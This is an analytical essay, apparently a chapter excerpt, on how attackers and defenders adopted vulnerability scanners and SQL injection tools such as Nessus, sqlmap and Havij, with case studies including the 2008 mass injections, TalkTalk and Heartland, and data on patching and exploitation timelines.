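Renaud Deraison began the Nessus project in 1998 and released the scanner under the General Public License (GPL), which allows anyone to read, change and redistribute a program's code. He co-founded Tenable in 2002. On 5 October 2005 he announced that the next version, Nessus 3, would be free of charge but no longer under the GPL. *Nessus security tool closes its source* (LeMay, 2005) reports that the reason for the change was that the licence was helping Tenable's competitors. By Deraison's count, 75,000 organisations used Nessus at the time.

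Earlier that year, while defending a smaller licence change, Deraison had said that two people wrote the whole engine and that Tenable, one other company and four individuals supplied 95 per cent of the plugins. Opening the code had therefore brought in few outside contributors, while leaving other firms free to build on it. Fyodor (2005), who wrote the free network scanner Nmap, forwarded the October announcement to Nmap's users and urged them to respond by supporting the free tools they relied on.

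Keeping Nessus from attackers was not among the reasons given for the change, which would have done little to achieve it. Anyone could still get Nessus 3 for free. *Nessus no longer open source* (Winters, 2005) reported that Nessus 2 remained under the GPL and that Deraison promised to keep maintaining it. Within a week, a group of British security researchers had decided to develop their own version from the old code, according to *Nessus scanner code forked* (Varghese, 2005). *Nessus 3.0* (ECT News Network, 2005) names OpenVAS among the new projects. OpenVAS was still available years later, when researchers compared it with Nessus and Google's Tsunami.

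A supplier who cannot recall a scanner can still stop updating it. An old copy of Nessus cannot find flaws that became public after its last update, so owners and intruders alike depend on somebody continuing to write plugins. Metasploit users depend on new modules in the same way. Withholding updates would affect sqlmap much less, because it needs no list of known flaws, and an old copy can find an injection flaw in a site written last week.

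## How attackers took up scanners and injection tools

The first public account of SQL injection, *NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998), appeared in the December 1998 issue of *Phrack*. It described a method for readers to try by hand and did not come with a program like sqlmap. Damele (2009) identifies rain.forest.puppy as the hacker Jeff Forristal. Microsoft's database accepted several commands in one request, so a visitor could add a command to the one the site sent. The visitor had to guess how each page built its query and adapt the added text to fit.

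According to rain.forest.puppy, a colleague reported this to Microsoft, which replied that it was not a problem. The article also recommended calling procedures stored in the database and passing the visitor's text to them as parameters, which is close to today's remedy. Owners and intruders therefore learned of the flaw and the fix on the same day, as they had with the flaws on SATAN's list.

It is much harder to say when intruders began to use the method. *How I hacked PacketStorm* (rain forest puppy, 2000), posted to the Bugtraq list in February 2000, describes getting into a security website through its discussion software. The post came a little over 13 months after the *Phrack* article, but the same person wrote both and also published a solution, so it doesn't date the first criminal use.

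### The mass injections of 2008

Microsoft's *SQL Injection Attack* (2008) explains that intruders used to aim SQL injection at particular sites whose database structure they already knew or had worked out. Late in 2007, attackers started using a method that worked on almost any vulnerable page written in ASP, a Microsoft system for building pages from a database. The injected command made the database go through its own tables and add a link to a malicious script wherever it found text, so the attacker no longer needed to know the tables' names.

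The first large wave came around New Year. SC Media's *Mass SQL injection attack compromises 70,000 websites* (2008) reported that the victims had little in common and included universities, government bodies and the software company CA. Analysts could tell the attack was automated but didn't know which program the attackers were using.

In April, the SANS Internet Storm Center, which tracks attacks for a security training institute, recovered the program from a site hosting malicious scripts. According to *The 10.000 web sites infection mystery solved* (Zdrnja, 2008), the user chose the link to plant. The program then contacted a server in China, apparently about payment, searched Google for pages likely to have the flaw, and attacked each one it found. SC Media's *Researchers determine source of SQL attacks* reported that researchers believed various criminals had used this program and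 others like it. Microsoft also blamed networks of hijacked computers, which had begun injecting code into sites to spread further.

Estimates of the damage depend on what people counted. Smith (2008), in *Hundreds of thousands of SQL injections*, searched for one of the planted links and got 226,000 results, while the news site The Register got 173,000 from the same search. Smith warned that the results were not all different websites. One site's owner found the link back in the database every other day. eWeek's *SQL Attacks* cites a report by the security firm Breach Security that put the total for 2008 at more than half a million sites.

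The attackers mostly wanted to reach the sites' visitors, whose browsers ran the planted script, rather than to take data from the databases. In the April wave, the script tried eight exploits on each visitor's computer and installed a program that watched for passwords. Even a site with few visitors was worth injecting, because adding it to the list took almost no effort.

On 24 June, ten weeks after Zdrnja's post, Microsoft (2008) published an advisory pointing site owners to three free tools. One was Scrawlr, a Hewlett-Packard scanner that followed a site's links and looked for injection flaws, but it tested only the values in web addresses, not form fields or cookies. The other two were a filter for hostile requests and a program that searched ASP code for injection flaws. Companies that had already bought a web scanner did not have to wait for these tools, but many of the owners whose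 sites the attackers found through Google probably had no scanner.

### Havij, Anonymous and LulzSec

Unlike the 2008 program, which did the same thing to every site, Havij let its user pick a site and copy its database from a point-and-click Windows program. An Iranian security company, ITSecTeam, distributed Havij, which Sonatype's *Cybercriminals Love Affair with Havij Spells SQL Injection Trouble* (2012) dates to the spring of 2010. In *The Havij SQL Injection Tool* (2011), Ullrich thought sqlmap was more capable than Havij but harder to use. Hunt pointed out in *Hacking is child's play* that anyone could find video lessons on YouTube.

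Attackers regularly probed the website of the SANS Internet Storm Center, where Ullrich worked. In earlier years most of them had tried remote file inclusion, which tricks a site into running a file from the attacker's server. By June 2011 SQL injection attempts had increased substantially, and Havij accounted for much of the increase.

Imperva, a company that sells protection for websites and databases, described Havij as heavily used among hackers. Yet only two of about 60 security professionals in an impromptu poll knew the program. The poll was not scientific, as the company acknowledged, but it suggests that a tool can be common among attackers and still unknown to many defenders.

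Skilled hackers as well as novices used Havij, a point-and-click tool. Imperva's *The Anatomy of an Anonymous Attack* describes a 25-day campaign in 2011 by the activist network Anonymous, and Help Net Security's *How Anonymous attacked the Vatican* identifies the target as the Vatican. According to ITBusiness.ca, the organisers spent 18 of the 25 days recruiting supporters. TechCentral.ie's *Anatomy of an Anonymous Attack* reports that 10 to 15 skilled hackers then looked for flaws with Havij, the commercial web scanner Acunetix and the free scanner Nikto. When the hackers failed to steal any data, they asked the less skilled supporters to help flood the site with traffic.

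The evidence that LulzSec, a smaller group active in the same year, used such tools is weaker than its reputation suggests. *YASH yet another Sony hack* (2011) reproduces a statement in which its members boasted that they had entered Sony Pictures' website through "a very simple SQL injection" and reached the details of more than a million users. They said they had copied only samples because taking everything would have taken several more weeks. According to eWeek, the later indictment of an alleged member also describes SQL injection. Neither account names Havij or any other tool.

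LulzSec did use automation elsewhere. Chat logs in Imperva's *Analyzing the Lulzsec Attacks* show a member offering the others a program for remote file inclusion, which the group used to make websites take part in traffic floods. According to a security specialist in eWeek's *Sony Woes Continue With SQL Injection Attacks*, an intruder seems to have used an automated injection tool against Sony's music business in Greece that spring. That description could fit any of a dozen programs.

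### TalkTalk and the state election boards

In October 2015 attackers used SQL injection to take the personal details of 156,959 customers from the British telecoms company TalkTalk, including 15,656 bank account numbers. They got in through three old web pages that TalkTalk had inherited from a business it bought in 2009. The blog post isecguy's *TalkTalk hit with record £400,000 fine over poor security* (2016), which summarises the penalty notice from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, names the tool as sqlmap, though the ICO's own timeline, *TalkTalk cyber attack*, does not name it. A 17-year-old later admitted attacking the site, according to Decision Marketing's *17-year-old lad pleads guilty to TalkTalk ‘car crash’*.

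The teenager was one of many people who attacked the site, and they were not working as a gang. People made more than 600 attempts on the site in the days before the breach, and somebody else tried to download a database. Out-Law (2016), citing the Crown Prosecution Service, confirms that the teenager had posted the flaw's location on a website for others to use. Another attacker, whom TheJournal.ie (2019) describes as one of many, targeted at least six organisations and threatened to sell their stolen data unless they paid in Bitcoin. TheJournal.ie puts TalkTalk's losses at £77 million. It also says that the attackers used "software called 'SQL injection'", but SQL injection is a technique, so news reports are not a reliable source for the names of tools.

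The best-documented case is from the following summer and is described in the FBI's *Targeting Activity Against State Board of Election Systems* (2016), a warning sent to US organisations on 18 August. In late June, somebody scanned a state election board's website with Acunetix and found an injection flaw. The intruder then exploited it with sqlmap, taking most of the data in mid-July. The intruder also used DirBuster, which looks for hidden pages by trying likely names. A penetration tester might have used the same tools in the same order.

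Investigators could identify the programs because the intruder had not hidden them. Acunetix had requested a non-existent file with "Acunetix" in its name, and sqlmap's name also appeared in the logs. The FBI warned that some of these traces are easy to fake and that others would not appear in every sqlmap attack. An election official quoted by Threatpost believed the intruder had accessed the records of fewer than 200,000 people.

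In August an intruder tried to break into another state's election system from an internet address also used in the first break-in. Nextgov's *FBI* (2016) reported that the methods resembled those of suspected Russian attacks, but the FBI's warning called the intruder "an unknown actor". Thousands of people use sqlmap, so its use reveals little about who an attacker is, whereas a custom program gives investigators code to compare with other attacks. The warning also advised local governments to scan their own websites, especially for SQL injection.

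### From borrowed tools to tools made for crime

Dougherty said that sqlmap had been used in successful break-ins but gave no example. The remark still carries some weight because Dougherty wrote the paper for US-CERT, the US government's computer emergency team. MITRE's public catalogue of attackers' methods lists two groups as users of sqlmap: Ajax Security Team, which researchers believe operates from Iran, and APT41, a Chinese group that combines spying for the state with theft for profit. It also lists one campaign, Operation Digital Eye. Ajax Security Team also used Havij, according to Y-Security's *S0224 Havij* (2018), a copy of another MITRE entry. MITRE compiles these entries from published investigations, so a short list does not mean that few groups use sqlmap.

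Some criminals have continued to rely entirely on public software. Dark Reading reported that when the security firm Group-IB examined a server belonging to a group it called GambleForce, it found only publicly available tools. The group seemed to have picked each one for its use in SQL injection.

Other attackers have paid for more convenient tools, such as Katyusha, a scanner that Recorded Future examined. Katyusha tests a list of websites for injection flaws and can copy the databases automatically. It includes sqlmap's reports, and its user can control it through the messaging service Telegram. When a scan ends, Katyusha shows how popular each vulnerable site is, so that the user can start with the most profitable.

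Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, traced some unfamiliar injection attempts to a private program called Swiss Army Suite. A member of an underground forum had pirated the program and posted a cracked copy. A Google search for the program's distinctive test text returned 703,000 results, which were pages that had recorded an attempt rather than sites with a flaw. About 40 per cent of the attempts that Palo Alto's own equipment detected came from US addresses. That is weak evidence of where the attackers live, because the program can send its traffic through other people's computers.

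Swiss Army Suite uses search engines to find targets, as the 2008 program did. Site owners have little use for this feature because they already know the address of the site they want to test. sqlmap and Acunetix gave attackers the same abilities as defenders, but the programs criminals made for themselves also helped them choose victims among millions of strangers' websites.

### How soon after release?

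The table sets each tool's release beside the earliest evidence that attackers used it. SATAN, from the previous section, is there for comparison.

| Tool | Release | Earliest evidence of use in attacks | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| SATAN | April 1995 | Incident first reported in September 1994 | About minus 7 months |
| 2008 mass-injection program | No public release known | Attacks from late 2007, program recovered in April 2008 | None: attackers had it first |
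| Havij | Spring 2010 | Attacks on the SANS website, described in June 2011 | At most about 15 months |
| sqlmap | Before June 2011 | Break-ins mentioned in 2012; TalkTalk in October 2015 | Unknown |
| Acunetix | 2011 or earlier | Anonymous campaign in 2011 | Unknown |

Only the figure for Havij is a lag in the ordinary sense. It is an upper limit because Ullrich was describing a trend already well under way, so the first attack with Havij must have come earlier, perhaps within weeks of its release. The SATAN figure is doubtful because the scan may have come late in that incident.

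Dougherty's remark puts attackers' first use of sqlmap in 2012 or earlier. The first case with a named victim and a date is TalkTalk, three years later, and even there the tool is identified only second-hand. The gap reflects how rarely investigators publish such details, rather than slow adoption by criminals.

Victims also have to notice an attack before anyone can date it. The UK regulator found that attackers had injected TalkTalk's pages in July 2015 and again in early September, and that the company missed both attacks because it wasn't monitoring the pages. If the October attack had been quieter, there might be no TalkTalk case. Careful intruders are the least likely to appear in such records, because they change the name a tool leaves behind or clean up afterwards. The table is therefore better evidence that attackers took up these tools than of how quickly they did so, and it can't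 show which tools they took up fastest.

### Why attackers keep using the same tools

Attackers who could write a new exploit often reuse old ones. Luca Allodi and Fabio Massacci model such attackers as "work-averse", meaning that they keep using a few exploits because developing another takes effort.

Suppose an attacker has *D* days to spend and a tool that breaks into *a* sites a day. Writing a better tool would take *T* days, during which the attacker breaks into nothing, and it would then break into *b* sites a day. The new tool is worth writing only if

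*b* × (*D* − *T*) > *a* × *D*.

If an attacker has 90 days and writing a new tool takes 30 of them, the new tool has to handle more than one and a half times as many sites per day as the old one to be worth writing. If the old tool handles 10 sites a day and the new one handles 14, the attacker would reach only 840 sites by switching, instead of 900. But if someone else gives away a better tool, switching takes almost no time, and any improvement is worthwhile. This kind of attacker will therefore adopt free tools quickly but be slow to invent new ones.

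Repairs can give an attacker a reason to write a new tool. If site owners fix enough flaws to cut the old tool's yield from 10 sites a day to five, the new tool yields 840 sites in total and the old one 450.

GambleForce is consistent with this, as is the campaign against the Vatican, where the skilled hackers gave up on stealing data and flooded the site with traffic instead. Somebody did spend time writing the 2008 program, but if many criminals shared it, the effort per user was small. Selling a program, as with Katyusha, similarly spreads the effort across its users. One person who likes programming or wants the money can equip many others who would never have written the tool themselves.

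The model works badly for an attacker who wants one particular victim. Someone who needs the voter records of a certain state doesn't care how many other sites a tool could break into. Such an attacker will use free tools first if they work, but may spend months on a new method if they don't.

### Novices, mass criminals or states

Novices gained the most new ability. A person who could not have written an injection by hand in 1998 could learn to use Havij from a video in 2011. A 17-year-old helped set off the TalkTalk breach, one of Britain's most notorious, mainly by finding the flaw and telling other people about it. But Decision Marketing's report suggests that it took more capable hackers to turn such discoveries into serious crime. Novices with Havij also had to choose their sites one at a time, unless they used a second program to find them.

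States probably gained the least from these tools. They can employ people who write their own, and sqlmap mainly saves those people time. Using it also helps states hide their involvement somewhat, if investigators can't tell from the software alone whether an attacker is a spy or a student. The public record may understate how much states use such programs, since they have more reason than most attackers to hide it.

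Measured by the number of sites reached, mass criminals gained the most. The 2008 attackers reached hundreds of thousands of sites because their program removed the two tasks that had kept SQL injection slow, finding vulnerable pages and learning how each database was arranged. They could profit from sites that no spy or activist would have looked at. The breach at the payment processor Heartland showed that theft from one large company could do more damage than thousands of these small infections. But a large company could afford to look for its own flaws, while most owners of the sites found through Google either could not or did not know they needed to.

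## How defenders took up scanners, and who was left out

In late 1996, when site owners had been able to download SATAN for about 19 months, its co-author Dan Farmer used it to scan other people's machines. The results are an early measure of how many owners had dealt with the flaws it could find.

### Farmer's survey of 1996

For *Shall We Dust Moscow?*, Farmer (1996) tested about 2,200 computers in November and December of that year. Most ran sex sites or the websites of banks, credit unions, newspapers and US federal bodies, which Farmer found through the web directory Yahoo. The rest were a comparison group picked more or less at random from a list of machines on the internet. Farmer ran the scanner SATAN at a modest setting and added some simple tests for well-known flaws, but did not break into any of the computers. Farmer ran the tests without the owners' permission, and a newspaper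 report, *SATAN uncovers high risk of Web attack*, quotes him as saying that very few would have replied to a request.

Farmer sorted the problems into two groups. A "red" problem left a machine wide open to attack, usually by anyone who typed a few commands or ran a published program. A "yellow" problem was less serious, or suggested a red one that only a more intrusive test could confirm. The table gives the results from Farmer's *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996).

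| Type of site | Machines | Red or yellow problem | Red problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Banks | 660 | 68% | 36% |
| Credit unions | 274 | 51% | 20% |
| US federal sites | 47 | 62% | 38% |
| Newspapers | 312 | 70% | 39% |
| Sex sites | 451 | 66% | 26% |
| All of these | 1,734 | 65% | 31% |
| Random group | 469 | 33% | 17% |

Farmer called all these figures upper limits. Venema later recalled a higher figure, three quarters, but in the original that is Farmer's estimate of how many sites an intruder could enter with significant effort.

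The prominent sites did about twice as badly as the random machines. Farmer's main explanation was that they ran too many services, such as a web server, a mail server and staff accounts, on the same computer. An outside provider often managed the machine, and a bank's website at the time did little more than advertise the bank, so a break-in would not have let anyone steal money. A third of the prominent sites were wide open, so most owners probably had not both scanned their machines and repaired what they found. Some may have run SATAN and ignored its report, and some of Farmer's tests were not yet in the public version.

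Few owners seem to have noticed the survey. Farmer's *Testing methodology* reports three e-mails, two from the 1,734 prominent sites and one from the random group. Two of the prominent sites and four of the random machines probed Farmer's computer in return. Others probably noticed and kept quiet. One administrator, whose letter appears in Farmer's *Footnotes*, blocked Farmer's computer within ten minutes of the first scan, but admitted that the scanned machine was probably vulnerable anyway because it ran a very old version of its mail program.

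A site that passed a scan could still have become vulnerable later. In a simulation, Farmer found that one new flaw in a popular file-transfer program would have made roughly another 24 per cent of the prominent sites vulnerable overnight.

Farmer expected three remedies. Outside specialists could monitor sites continuously, an organisation could give secure sites a "stamp of approval", and vendors could sell safer software to begin with, which would be the hardest. Farmer was wary of certifiers who both wrote a standard and made money from checking it. Within about ten years, the card industry had built something close to the first two.

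### Contracts, government orders and free scans

*Heartland Payment Systems* (Cheney, 2010), a paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, reports that five card networks, including Visa and MasterCard, founded the PCI Security Standards Council in 2006. The Council manages the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which applies to every business that stores, processes or transmits card data. The standard is a private rule, but the card companies can fine businesses that break it or stop them from taking cards.

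The standard requires internet-facing systems to pass a scan at least once every three months, carried out by a vendor approved by the PCI Security Standards Council. The Council's *Vulnerability Scans & Approved Scanning Vendors* (2024) defines a pass as a report with no flaws ranked medium or high. On paper, a business that fails has to repair the flaws and scan again until it passes. The Council recommends scanning more often, since a flaw published the day after a scan could otherwise go unnoticed for three months.

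For years the rule did not cover the many small online shops that send customers to another company's payment page or embed such a page in their own. Version 4 of the standard added them because breaches were hitting these merchants "at alarming rates", according to the PCI Security Standards Council's *Vulnerability Scans and Approved Scanning Vendors*. An intruder who controls a shop's page can redirect customers to a false payment form, even if the payment company's systems are secure. These shops were meeting the scanning requirement for the first time in 2024, about 18 years after the Council was founded.

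The US government ordered its own departments to use scanners. In 2012, the Defense Department chose Nessus as the engine of its standard scanning suite. In October 2022, CISA's Binding Operational Directive 23-01 required civilian agencies to scan all the machines they could find on their networks for vulnerabilities every 14 days, starting in April 2023.

CISA offers free scans to organisations outside the federal government, which choose whether to enrol. Cybersecurity Dive reports that enrolment among operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water, nearly doubled in two years to 7,791 organisations by August 2024. StateTech's *New CISA Data Highlights Agency's Value to States, Localities* (2025) reports that more than 12,000 state, local, federal and tribal bodies received some kind of security support, including scanning, in 2023 and 2024. The US has roughly 90,000 local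 governments, so most would have gone without the scanner even if all 12,000 bodies had been local governments that used it.

Some owners also paid people to attack their systems. Governments and large companies were already hiring teams for penetration tests when Farmer did the survey. In a bug bounty, an organisation pays any outsider who reports a flaw under its rules. Netscape offered one for its browser in 1995, and the Defense Department held its first, Hack the Pentagon, in 2016. A bounty gives many outsiders the permission they need to test a system lawfully, but an owner can run one only if it can afford the rewards and has staff to read the reports.

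Customers and insurers can act like a mandate. In interviews for a UK government survey, one small technology firm said it was looking into Cyber Essentials, a government-backed security certificate, only because clients were asking for it. A charity said insurance would be prohibitively expensive without the certificate. A large manufacturer could not get the certificate because its machines depended on old software.

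### Who scans now

Tenable, which makes Nessus, reported more than 40,000 customers in its *Form 10-K* for 2025, including about 65 per cent of the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, and about half of the Global 2000, a similar worldwide list. Many of the rest presumably buy from competitors such as Qualys and Rapid7, so nearly all of the largest companies must use scanners.

Tenable's figure of 40,000 covers organisations that buy its products, so it cannot be compared with the 75,000 that Deraison counted in 2005, when Nessus was free, to show that use has fallen. Large companies are a smaller share of Tenable's customers than its sales language suggests. Half of the Global 2000 is about 1,000 companies and 65 per cent of the Fortune 500 is 325, so together they would make up about 3 per cent of the customers even if no company were on both lists.

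Smaller organisations are harder to count. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026) covers 2,112 UK businesses and 1,085 charities, interviewed between August and December 2025. In the previous 12 months, 18 per cent of the businesses had carried out a vulnerability audit and 13 per cent a penetration test. Among charities, the shares were 10 and 7 per cent.

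An audit may not include a scan. In answer to a new question about what the audits had covered, 77 per cent of the businesses with an audit said it had checked whether they had a security strategy, and 65 per cent said it had covered the board's involvement in security discussions. Some of these audits may have consisted largely of interviews and paperwork. But a business that runs a scanner may have put it under "specific tools designed for security monitoring", which 32 per cent used. The share of businesses that scan could therefore be somewhat below 18 per cent or well above it.

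The survey is more useful for finding businesses that almost certainly do not scan. It listed six ways of looking for security risks, from risk assessments to mock phishing e-mails, and 48 per cent of businesses had done none of them. The share was 19 per cent among medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 employees), 9 per cent among large ones and 62 per cent among charities. A hosting company or IT supplier may have scanned a few of these organisations' sites without their knowledge.

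Large businesses are also more likely to be certified. Twelve per cent of them reported having Cyber Essentials Plus, which requires an outside technical check, compared with 2 per cent of all businesses.

A business with fewer than ten employees rarely has anyone who knows how to use a scanner. When interviewers asked these businesses for the person most responsible for security, they reached someone in an IT job only 3 per cent of the time. However, 44 per cent had an outside security provider, up from 39 per cent a year earlier. Using a provider may be a more realistic way for them to get scans than running Nessus themselves.

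### Heartland Payment Systems

Lack of money or staff does not explain the breach at Heartland Payment Systems, which passed card payments from more than 250,000 clients to the card networks and handled about 4.2 billion transactions a year. About 7 per cent of its IT staff worked on security. Much of the inside story comes from the company itself, through Cheney's record of a workshop in August 2009 where its chief executive, Robert Carr, explained the breach.

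Intruders got in through a SQL injection flaw in a web form whose code was about eight years old. The company's internal monitoring and its yearly internal and external audits had all missed the flaw. The US Department of Justice's indictment, *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (2009), dates the injection to about 26 December 2007.

The form was on Heartland's corporate network, and the card payments ran on a separate one. The intruders spent almost six months getting from one to the other while evading several antivirus products. The indictment alleges that they had tested their malicious software against about 20 such products beforehand. Once there, they installed a program that copied card numbers and expiry dates in transit, so encrypting stored card records would not have stopped them.

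In April 2008, about four months after the injection, an assessor certified that Heartland met the card standard. Electronic Payments International reports that the company announced the breach on 20 January 2009. A specialist investigator had needed six weeks to find the cause. By 12 March, Visa had taken Heartland off its list of compliant companies and put it on probation, according to *Visa puts Heartland on probation over breach but what about RBS WorldPay* (2009). Fox Rothschild's *Heartland Reestablishes PCI Compliance* (2009) reports that the company returned to compliance on 1 May and to the list on 4 May. Visa's *Heartland Payment Systems Agrees on Settlement* (2010) announced that Heartland would pay up to $60 million to the banks that had issued the Visa cards.

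The indictment alleges the theft of more than about 130 million card numbers from Heartland. When Gonzalez pleaded guilty, the US Department of Justice's *Major International Hacker Pleads Guilty for Massive Attack* cited "tens of millions" of cards, so the larger number is best treated as an allegation.

Visa and Heartland disagreed about who was to blame for the breach. At a Visa conference, an executive said that Heartland had validated its compliance but lacked "ongoing vigilance in maintaining compliance", according to *Visa Security Summit opens with no sympathy for Heartland*. Heartland replied that it had received its certificate in each of the past five years, Electronic Payments International reported. The dates support Heartland on this point. It may well have let other protections lapse after April 2008, but when the assessor certified the company, the web form already had the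 flaw and the intruders were already on the corporate network.

The assessor may never have tested the form. One of Carr's lessons was that auditors need a scope wide enough to find attack routes that start in a different network, as this one did. A scanner run only on the payment systems would have missed the flaw, just as a web scanner misses a page its crawler never reaches.

The indictment lists SQL injection attacks on four companies besides Heartland between August 2007 and January 2008: the convenience store chain 7-Eleven, a company related to the Hannaford supermarkets, and two unnamed retailers. The attackers picked targets partly from a list of Fortune 500 companies and visited stores to identify their payment equipment. Gonzalez gave the other attackers the injection text and malicious software. They could reuse what worked on one victim against the next, but Carr suspected that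 the firms certifying these companies did not share what they learned, because of competition and client confidentiality.

### Whether the mandates protected anyone

A congressional subcommittee considered this question in March 2009, two months after Heartland's announcement. The House Committee on Homeland Security's *Do the Payment Card Industry Data Standards Reduce Cybercrime?* (2010) records the subcommittee's chairwoman, Yvette Clarke, saying that Hannaford learned on 27 February 2008 that criminals were selling card numbers from its network. An assessor certified the company the next day. Bennie Thompson, who chaired the full committee, said the standard allowed companies to "check boxes, but not necessarily be secure". Smaller businesses could certify themselves.

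These cases show that a compliant company can still suffer a breach, which the card companies had already conceded. *Three processors breached, all claim to have been compliant* (Dissent, 2009) adds more examples. But such examples can't show how many break-ins the standard prevented, because a company that repaired a flaw in time had no breach to report. Measuring this would require comparing breach rates among similar companies with and without regular scans. Clarke, too, thought the standard had some value where no other requirement existed.

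CISA's scanning service is better evidence that scans lead to repairs. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the average time the service's critical-infrastructure users took to fix flaws fell from 60 to 30 days over two years, while enrolment nearly doubled. Some users were acting on the reports, but the size of the improvement is less certain because the newcomers may already have been quicker at repairs than the earlier users, and the figures come from the agency that runs the service.

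No report had listed the flaw at Heartland, so the breach was not a case of failing to act on one. The card rule gives a business a strong reason to scan and to repair what the scan finds. In the earlier formula, it raises both *s*, the share of sites scanned, and *f*, the share of detected flaws that owners repair. It does little to raise *d*, the share of flaws detected. It may even lower *d*, because a shop that needs a pass has a reason to prefer a vendor that finds less. Farmer had a similar worry about certifiers.

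If the owner of Rahaman's test shop had fixed everything in the scan report, between eight and 22 of the 29 flaws would still have been open, depending on which service did the scan. Both SQL injection flaws would have remained whichever service was used.

The mandates therefore probably gave real protection against known flaws in standard software, which a scanner can check for from a list, but much less against flaws in a site's own code. The PCI Security Standards Council's *I have had an external vulnerability scan completed by an ASV* warns that a scan report does not show that a business meets any other part of the standard. A small shop with no security staff may still take a pass to mean that its site is safe, which is the kind of false security Thompson warned of. This matters most for owners who would otherwise have paid for a penetration test, and there can't be many of those among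 the smallest businesses.

### Defenders and attackers compared

Attackers and defenders first used these tools at about the same time. Mitnick had SATAN only two weeks before the first outside experts did, and Nessus was open to everyone from the start. Attackers had their clearest lead, a matter of months, with the 2008 injection program. The dates for sqlmap and Acunetix are too poor to show which side used them first.

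Nearly all very large companies use vulnerability scanners, but about half of UK businesses probably do not. There are no usable figures for the share of attackers who use them, though many attackers make their living from phishing and have no use for a scanner. Defenders who use scanners almost certainly outnumber attackers who do.

Attackers probably tested more public websites than defenders did, though the evidence is indirect because no study has counted the sites each side tested. Farmer alone scanned about 2,200 machines in two months with a free tool, and the 2008 attackers used Google to find their targets. Neither needed the owners' consent. Defenders' coverage grew one owner at a time, fastest where a payment card contract or a government order required scanning. Thousands of small sites were under no such requirement or had nobody to act on it.

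Inside company networks, where owners can scan with a login, the reverse was probably true. But Heartland's intruders got in through a public web form and then had almost six months to explore the internal network.

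## Why finding flaws faster did not mean fixing them faster

Critical-infrastructure operators that used CISA's free scans halved their repair time, but they still took 30 days on average to fix a flaw that a scanner had reported. Someone had to confirm the finding, work out who ran the affected machine, obtain or write the repair, test it and agree on a time to install it.

Scanning more often shortens only the time it takes to detect a flaw. If a company scans every 30 days, a newly published flaw goes undetected for 15 days on average, and daily scans cut that to half a day. But if the repair takes 43 days, a typical recent figure, the total falls only from 58 days to 43.5. Thirty times as many scans cut the total by a quarter, and scanning even more often could save at most another half day.

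### How many systems are still exposed

A simple model shows what slow repairs cost. Suppose owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every *h* days. Half are still open after *h* days and a quarter after 2*h*, so the share still exposed on day *t* is

2^(−*t*/*h*).

This is the share of systems still vulnerable when attacks begin on day *t*. The table gives that share for two patching speeds and two start dates for the attacks.

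| | Attacks begin on day 63 | Attacks begin on day 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Half patched every 32 days | 26% | 90% |
| Half patched every 43 days | 36% | 92% |

The inputs are only illustrative. The 63 days (2018–19) and 5 days (2023) are averages from the security firm Mandiant. The 32 and 43 days are medians from the telecoms company Verizon for more recent years, and Verizon counts from a different starting point. Still, the table shows that earlier attacks matter more than slower patching. Earlier attacks alone raise exposure from 26 to 90 per cent, compared with 36 per cent for slower patching alone. To get back to 26 per cent on day 5, owners would have to patch half of the remaining vulnerable systems every two and a half days.

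If attackers strike before a patch exists, *t* is negative and every system running the software is exposed. The model also assumes that owners keep patching at the same rate, but in practice they slow down.

### Time to patch

The 2026 edition of Verizon's yearly *Data Breach Investigations Report* covers the year to October 2025. It puts the median time to patch a flaw fully at 43 days from detection, up from 32, according to CyberScoop's *Attackers hit vulnerabilities hard last year, making exploits the top entry point*. IT Brew's *By the numbers* says this figure is for flaws that attackers have already used and that CISA has listed publicly, so owners had strong reason to fix them quickly. The more than 13,000 organisations in the study fully fixed only 26 per cent of the listed flaws, down from 38 per cent the year before.

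*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026), which draws on more than a billion repair records from the scanner company Qualys, reports that 35 per cent of cases were still open 28 days after CISA listed the flaw, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. Each case is a listed flaw on a particular machine. In the model, 35 per cent on day 28 means that owners patch half of the remaining cases every 18 or 19 days, so the share would drop below 9 per cent around day 64 and keep falling. The real curve flattens out at about 9 per cent, or some 47 million cases. Some of these are probably on forgotten machines or in products whose makers have stopped issuing patches. An attacker who scans widely can keep exploiting the remaining cases for years.

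Qualys also gives a median of nine days from detection to repair, compared with Verizon's 43, probably because Qualys counts each machine separately, while Verizon counts a flaw as fully patched only when an organisation has dealt with every affected machine. An organisation with 27 affected machines that fixes half of the remainder every nine days gets down to the last one after about 43 days. Both figures can therefore be right, but the longer one is more relevant to an intruder, who may need only one unpatched machine.

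The slowdown seems to come from a growing workload rather than laziness. By Abbasi's count, Qualys's customers repaired 63.7 million cases before CISA listed the flaw, 30 per cent more than the year before. But the total number of cases grew by 78 per cent, so the share repaired that early fell from 16.6 to 12.1 per cent. Part of the growth in cases may reflect more customers with more machines. Qualys also sells automated repair, so it has an interest in showing that people cannot keep up.

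### Time to exploit

Google's Mandiant measures the average time from the release of a patch to the first known attack. SC Media's *Threat actors exploit zero days within 5 days, says Google’s Mandiant* gives 63 days for 2018–19, 32 for 2021–22 and five for 2023. For 2025, *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimated mean of minus seven days, meaning that the first known attack came an average of seven days before the patch.

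Secondary accounts sometimes misread this figure. xm4ch1ne's *The find-fix asymmetry* (2026), for example, treats the series as medians, which would mean that attackers used the typical exploited flaw a week before its patch. The figures are means, which do not imply that. Suppose attackers use seven flaws 19 days before the patch and three others 21 days after it. The mean is minus seven days, but owners have three weeks to patch three of the flaws and cannot patch the other seven before the attacks.

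The drop in average time to exploit to five days overstates how much less time owners have once a patch is out. Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* attributes the drop partly to a larger share of zero-days and partly to quicker attacks on known flaws. *Analysis of 2023 Time-to-Exploit Trends* (matthewnichols, 2024), a summary on Google's forum, reports that attackers used 97 of the 138 exploited flaws from 2023 as zero-days and the other 41 after a patch was out. The average could also understate the change, because victims often don't disclose when an attack began, and CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* notes that some of the dates are estimates.

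Most of the fall also happened before AI could have caused it. The average had reached five days by 2023, when language-model agents were still poor at this work, and Mandiant did not consider even 2025 a year in which breaches resulted directly from AI.

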